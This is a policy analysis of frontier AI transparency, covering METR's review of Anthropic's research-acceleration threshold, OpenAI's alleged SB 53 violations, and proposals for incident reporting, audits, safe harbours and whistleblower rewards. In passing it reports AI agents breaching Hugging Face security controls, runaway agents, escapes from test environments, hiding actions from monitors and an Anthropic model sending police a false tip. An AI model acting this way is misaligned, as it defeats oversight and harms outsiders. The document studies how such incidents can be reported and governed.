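Anthropic reports on its internal use of AI in detail. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, has 186 pages. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company disclosed in the report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its production systems. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the company's decision to reveal much that it didn't have to, "some of it rather alarming".

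The disputed part concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

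Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and published its response on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Brinsa writes that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

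In May, METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's previous report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. METR's objection in May was that the evidence was weak, whereas in August Anthropic had better evidence than it showed the public.

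### How METR measured the acceleration

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company between August and October, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

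The main published measure is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the models were improving 1.9 times as fast.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
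| Alternative analyses of the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The measured acceleration depends heavily on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that a slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger. If the baseline had been a faster period in which the index rose by 12 points a year, the 19 points would be only 1.6 times as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newest internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

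METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

A developer can choose between very different numbers when it describes a speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra shows that a figure that large could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Progress in capabilities comes from more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. New methods in turn require researchers' work and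 computing power for experiments. If these two inputs are equally important and the computing power doesn't grow any faster, researchers must work about nine times as fast to triple the rate of new methods. A developer could therefore report "12 times" to impress investors and "twice" to reassure a supervisor, and both reports might be honest.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic did so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

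Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible because it allowed much more openness on other subjects. It could have redacted or vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. METR also studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic seems to have been most secretive about information that would help a competitor.

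Outsiders need that same information to check how fast research is moving. METR took no payment, but it depends on developers for access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect future access. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A supervisor with legal powers could insist on such a check and keep the results from rivals. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

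### Concealment, error or rapid change?

Anthropic moved towards METR's view within days. In the filing for its stock market launch, it had warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The disclosure appeared in a document for investors, who can sue over misleading omissions.

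Rapid change explains part of the difference between August and November. The August report assessed models as of mid-July, while METR's data ran until late October and included newer ones. But METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in the summer, and Anthropic had privately acknowledged this possibility.

The August statement may not have been an error either. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI had raised the rate by a factor of only 1.8. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could therefore have been true of AI's contribution even in October. Anthropic's threshold is easier to meet, because overall progress must double but AI need only be a plausible cause.

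The public wording was still misleadingly definite. Anthropic knew that the estimate was close to two and that the true figure might be higher, but it told the public only that the figure was lower. This was partial disclosure to the public, but the evidence for concealment is weak because Anthropic gave METR the private version and allowed it to publish the discrepancy.

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic underreported to a supervisor, because its summaries to California are confidential. They may have contained the public wording, the private wording or neither. A summary that only described the catastrophic risk as low would have been consistent with METR's assessment.

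### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains the allegation. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that California requires. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

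OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had evaluated the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to serious risks. Under that policy, it gave Astra the highest risk rating for cyberattacks, so it didn't hide every alarming result. But the Midas Project says the policy has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's runaway agents had made most prominent.

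The allegation looks strong on the missing tiers, since anyone can compare the framework with the documents OpenAI released. But OpenAI could have assessed the risk without publishing a tier, so the missing tiers don't show that it skipped the assessment. Only California's attorney general can sue under the law, and no enforcement action over the allegation is publicly known. Three violations would cost at most $3 million.

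SB 53 binds each developer to a framework that the developer writes itself. A company that promises four precise ratings can be caught omitting them, but one that promises to "consider" the same risks probably can't be caught breaking that promise. Fines for broken promises may therefore lead developers to promise less, unless the law also sets a minimum. The Midas Project could check OpenAI's promises only because they concerned public documents, so it couldn't do the same for a confidential summary of internal use.

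### A report that a supervisor could check

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published their reporting standard in April 2026. They designed it to satisfy California's and New York's laws and the EU code, though it goes beyond the legal minimum. It covers the danger that AI models misbehave on their own and the danger that employees misuse them. For each, the developer presents evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

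Suppose a developer gives a new model access to the code that trains its successors. For means, the developer would report how well the model does AI research and whether it can hide its actions from monitors. For motive, it would report experiments that appear unmonitored to the model, and any misbehaviour that staff have observed. Delaney and colleagues want a deliberately low threshold for reporting such misbehaviour, so that developers include much that falls short of a critical safety incident. For opportunity, the developer would describe the model's permissions and how it tested its monitoring.

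The developer would also have to give the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain why it left out any listed evidence. Without an explanation, a supervisor can't tell whether the developer withheld a result or never ran the test. Details about employees would go in a separate confidential annex, because those details could help a malicious insider.

A supervisor could compare many of the figures in such a report with records that developers probably keep. These examples draw on Delaney and colleagues' standard and the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

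| What the developer reports | Possible check |
|---|---|
| How many employees can use the model | Access logs |
| Share of the computing power for running models that goes to internal ones | Data centre usage records |
| Computing power spent on experiments that AI designed | Experiment logs |
| Share of changes to training code that a human expert reviewed | The code's review history |
| Misbehaviour that staff observed | A sample of monitoring alerts |
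| How much faster employees think AI makes them | No direct record |

For instance, a developer might report that human experts reviewed 90% of the changes to its training code. The supervisor could pick 100 changes at random and look for the reviews. If it found reviews for only 60, the reported figure would almost certainly be wrong. It might also check how long the reviews took, since an engineer can't properly review a thousand lines in ten seconds.

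Delaney and colleagues leave the developer to judge whether a system poses a higher risk than every model it has released, and require a report only if it does. A developer that underestimates the risk may therefore never file the report that would reveal the mistake. A supervisor could reduce this problem by requiring a short entry for every new model available to more than a certain number of staff, whatever the developer thinks of the risk.

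The standard also requires faster reporting than the state laws do. If a new model or a serious incident undermines the developer's previous safety argument, the developer must send an update within 14 days. Even if neither happens, it must report every quarter. If AI has doubled the pace of research, a supervisor that waits three months for a report misses what used to be six months of progress.

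## Designs proposed for frontier developers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Since the breach, researchers, state officials, members of Congress and OpenAI itself have proposed ways to widen or replace the law.

### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

Most of the proposals would make reporting mandatory. Arnold and Llerena argue that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, would extend the duty to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) justifies a legal duty on national security grounds and compares frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation. But it covers only models that companies have deployed, so it would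 not cover a model breaking out during internal testing.

In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). The rules it wanted would require incident reports, independent assessment, monitoring for misalignment and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. A developer that expects to disclose anyway may prefer a legal duty, because its rivals must then disclose too. Stanciuc cautions that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind.

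Federal agencies have so far relied mostly on voluntary reports. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). But NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published that month, is voluntary guidance, and notifying the government is ninth among its ten practices. The agencies expect technical methods to keep changing, and they can revise guidance faster than Congress can amend a law.

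Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the developers use the agreement.

Other researchers, including Dixon and Frase (2024) in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries to discuss how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. As with Europe's aviation rules, a duty to report works best when outsiders could notice a missing report, so voluntary reports would still matter for incidents that only a few engineers saw.

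### Which incidents would count

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The definition fits the Hugging Face breach well but leaves out the wiki incident, because anyone could edit DSEwiki. OpenAI published its request two weeks before the wiki incident became public.

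The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is broader. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, and it would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, explains that three of the bill's four triggers for reporting require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to provoke it, and loss of control. The commentary interprets an escape from a test environment as a loss of control, but recommends that Congress define "loss of control".

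The federal guidance has the broadest definition of an incident. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not they affect an outsider. It also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

| Rule or proposal | Would it cover the Hugging Face breach? | Would it cover the wiki incident? |
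|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | No, according to state officials | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's proposed amendment | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | Arguable |
| Federal guidance (voluntary) | Yes | Probably |

A wider definition brings in more reports, but they may still contain little information. Arnold and Llerena criticize existing state laws for requiring little more than the date and a short summary. They list questions that a useful report would answer, including whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. If OpenAI had been required to answer that question in a report on Hugging Face in July, it would have had to mention the wiki, unless the people who wrote the report didn't know about it.

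Reporting deadlines can also allow long delays. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. As with crash reports, a deadline that starts at discovery gives more time to a company that is slow to look for incidents. If the deadline starts at the incident instead, a developer can miss it without having been dishonest. A rule could start the deadline at discovery and separately require developers to review their agents' logs within, say, two weeks.

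### Confidential reporting

SB 53 already exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and employees' reports from California's public records law, so a journalist who asks the Office of Emergency Services for a developer's incident reports can expect a refusal. But a plaintiff can still seek the developer's own copies, as with banks and airlines. Developers also lack the federal protection that banks have for privileged documents they show to supervisors.

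The law lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That permission doesn't mention the summaries of internal-use risk, which the office must restrict to staff who need them.

Arnold and Llerena object to such restrictions in state laws. They expect assessments of unreleased models to be among the best sources of information about national security threats, which states often lack the expertise and resources to handle. They write that a report is much less useful if it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

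The case for restricting access is that every additional recipient could leak the report. A developer may also worry more about how a federal agency would use a summary than about how a state emergency office would. If wider sharing leads developers to write vaguer summaries, federal officials may gain very little.

A law could limit this problem by naming the agencies that may receive the summaries and holding them to the same secrecy. The EU's AI Act already allows some sharing with governments outside the EU that sign confidentiality agreements.

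Too much secrecy also keeps useful warnings from other developers, as it kept information about stapler failures from surgeons. GovAI wants authorities to make sure lessons reach the whole industry, while Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine reports and remove their names. But anonymity is hard to maintain in such a small industry. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would contain roughly five companies. If a summary mentioned that one of them had lost control of a coding model in March, rivals might identify it by remembering which company had suspended its coding agents that month. To make this less likely, the authority could delay publication or describe only the technical fault.

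### Safe harbour

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly. An earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

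*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the conditional protection described in the first section to firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. It also proposes protecting people who carry out audits and safety research in good faith, as long as auditors follow established best practices. It warns against creating a "liability gap".

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends incident reports and safe harbours as one package, but its safe harbours protect outside evaluators, who could otherwise face legal threats for testing a company's model. This protection raises p in the first section's inequality, because more people can safely look for problems, but it doesn't reduce what the developer loses by reporting. It does little for models that only the developer's staff can use.

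The main danger of granting immunity for reported incidents is that a developer will report just to gain it. For example, a developer might learn that a newspaper is about to reveal that its AI agents broke into a hospital's network. It would then report the break-in first and escape the penalty, even though the public was about to find out anyway. A developer could also report hundreds of vaguely described events in the hope that one would cover whatever came out later.

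The EPA's exclusions, such as the one for violations that others would probably have found, would prevent some of this. A safe harbour could also require developers to describe each incident specifically. The authority would still have to check that the developer had fixed the cause, as the FAA's experience with airlines showed.

A more cautious option is to protect the report but not the conduct. The state couldn't use the developer's own account as evidence against it, but could still prove the violation from server logs, and the hospital could still sue. A developer would gain nothing from the Friday filing, because the break-in would be as punishable as before. Preserving the logs is therefore important. GovAI wants rules on what data developers must keep, and under the federal guidance, they should collect and retain evidence.

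This protection removes the added risk of writing a candid account of an incident, but developers remain liable for the incident itself and may therefore consider the protection too weak. It should help most with near misses, where nobody has been hurt and the report may be what the company's lawyers fear most.

### Credit on a small fine

California's law sets no reduced penalty for a developer that promptly reports its own violation. The fine depends on how serious the violation was, so the attorney general could seek a smaller one from a developer that came forward, but the developer couldn't count on it. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to consider self-reporting when they fine most companies, but doesn't list it as a factor in its separate rules on fines for developers of general-purpose models.

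Adding a discount for self-reporting to SB 53 would achieve little, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer has missed the deadline for reporting an incident and nobody has noticed. It will lose $5 million through cancelled contracts and delayed research if it reports the incident or somebody else exposes it. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it also pays the full fine. The table shows how likely detection must be before reporting is cheaper on average than staying silent, with SB 53's fine and with a hypothetical fine of $100 million.

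| Reduction for reporting late | With a $1 million fine | With a $100 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 92% | 52% |
| 75% | 88% | 29% |
| 100% | 83% | 5% |

Even if California waived the whole fine, the developer would come forward only if it thought the chance of detection was above 83%. With the larger fine, a 75% reduction would be enough to persuade it to come forward if it thought the chance was 29%.

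Under the larger fine, a complete waiver would also let developers miss the deadline, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and report later at no extra cost. With a 75% reduction, a developer that reports late still pays $25 million more than one that reports on time.

A rule might let a developer that missed a reporting deadline pay a quarter of the usual fine if it reports within 21 days of discovering the omission and before an authority or journalist asks about it. The developer would also have to preserve its records and correct the cause. Deliberate omissions could qualify for a smaller reduction, perhaps 50%, because excluding them would leave a manager who regretted hiding an incident with no financial reason to admit it.

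IAPS suggests a kind of bond that could reward developers for volunteering lawful but worrying facts, which a lower penalty can't do. Developers would deposit money before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. For example, a developer might deposit $100 million and recover $20 million a year. Good faith would be hard to judge, though, because a developer with nothing to report looks much like one that hides everything. The scheme could withhold each repayment until inspectors had checked a sample of the developer's reports against its logs. It would also be hard to attract the developers with the most to hide, because they have the least reason to join.

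### Outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI generally. It recommends that the leading developers soon adopt the second, at which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A supervisor therefore can't rely on today's audits to uncover deliberate concealment. Audits can still make concealment harder, because a developer would have to mislead people who interview its staff and examine its records.

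Developers can also influence their auditors, since they usually control access and may pay the fees. The paper recommends standard contracts, so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also proposes a new body to supervise the auditors. These measures have drawbacks, because few people have the necessary expertise and many of them have worked for developers or hope to.

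California has begun to regulate AI auditors. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recently signed SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire an auditor, since the governor's office lists mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal. The FRONTIER Act would require annual independent audits of large developers and continuing assessment of the largest.

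*Frontier AI Auditing* would give full audit reports to a company's board and executives, but to regulators only "in some cases". Regulators should normally receive the full reports too, because audits can help them detect underreporting only if they see the results.

### Inspection and minimum tests

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, takes its title from the approach SB 53 follows. The law trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The report argues that California still needs stronger ways to assess AI models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined the state office that receives reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined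 OpenAI.

Authorities need legal powers to check developers' claims. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to be able to investigate, because authorities often won't know which details they need until after a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act gives the agency that receives reports no power to demand documents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The commentary suggests copying aviation, which separates the office that collects confidential reports from the investigators who examine crashes. It also recommends establishing the investigators by statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks, was not established by statute and could not compel evidence. The government dissolved it in January 2025, during an investigation.

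Investigators can examine only records that exist, so several proposals would also require developers to run tests. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring developers to report the results of risk assessments, without setting a minimum standard for the assessments, gives them a reason to do the assessments badly or skip them.

Under Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations, published in November, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. But officials can't require tests for dangers they don't foresee, and few would have expected trouble from the web research exercise that apparently led to the wiki incident. Arnold and Llerena propose letting agencies update the rules as they learn more. That helps after the first unexpected problem, but a developer is more likely to notice that problem if it monitors all its agents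 and keeps the records.

### Whistleblower rewards

An employee can tell the firm's supervisor about an unrecorded test or an omitted incident that an auditor might never find. Beri and Baker propose paying AI whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, the same range that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission already pay.

They studied 30 whistleblowers, whom they selected at random from public lists of notable cases, and found:

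| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees of the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Financial incentives played a part | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57% to 67% |
| Career suffered | 43% to 57% |
| Reported anonymously | 13% |

The ranges account for cases where public sources lacked the information. Half of the whistleblowers first raised the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80% eventually went to someone outside it.

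The study can't show how many more people a reward would bring forward, because its sample contains only people who spoke up successfully, and rewards were rarely available to them. Someone who would have reported for a reward, but judged the risk too great without one, would not appear in it. The high share with moral motives therefore doesn't show that rewards are unnecessary. Famous cases probably also involve unusually few anonymous whistleblowers, as Beri and Baker point out.

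Other evidence also supports paying for tips, including economics research that Beri and Baker cite. The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme led to more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, though some of those cases might have come to light without a reward.

A share of California's fine, however, would be a poor incentive. A whistleblower who received 10% to 30% of a $1 million fine would get $100,000 to $300,000. A researcher who earns more than that in a year and owns shares in the company could easily lose more by reporting. An effective reward would need either larger penalties or a fund that pays a fixed amount for information that proves important. A fixed payment could also cover internal AI use that is worrying but lawful, for which there may be no fine to take a share of.

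Rewards might also lead staff to take every concern straight to the authority, before the company has had a chance to fix it. A programme could reduce this risk by paying people who first reported internally and then waited a short time. Many employees would still care more about protection from retaliation than about rewards. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it does not protect employees who do so, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An earlier draft did.

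### Powers that make reporting more expensive

Some of the same proposals would give developers new reasons to stay silent. Newsom's recommendations would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

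The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for 45 days, and then for another 90, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Violating the order could cost up to $10 million a day. If a model earns its developer $20 million a day, a 45-day suspension would cost $900 million in revenue. If the developer thinks a candid report has even a 1% chance of leading to that suspension, sending the report has an expected cost of $9 million, which is nine times California's maximum fine for not sending it.

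A supervisor has to be able to act when it learns of an imminent catastrophe, and it shouldn't depend on the developer alone to tell it. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the independent organisations that assess the largest developers to report such dangers to the government within 72 hours. A developer that expects its assessor to report a danger has less to gain by keeping quiet about it. The bill has no equivalent requirement for smaller frontier developers.

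Congress may also override the states' rules. The first draft of the federal proposal, called the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in SB 53. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the bill does not make this override depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the override could survive, and developers might not have to report to either the states or the federal government.
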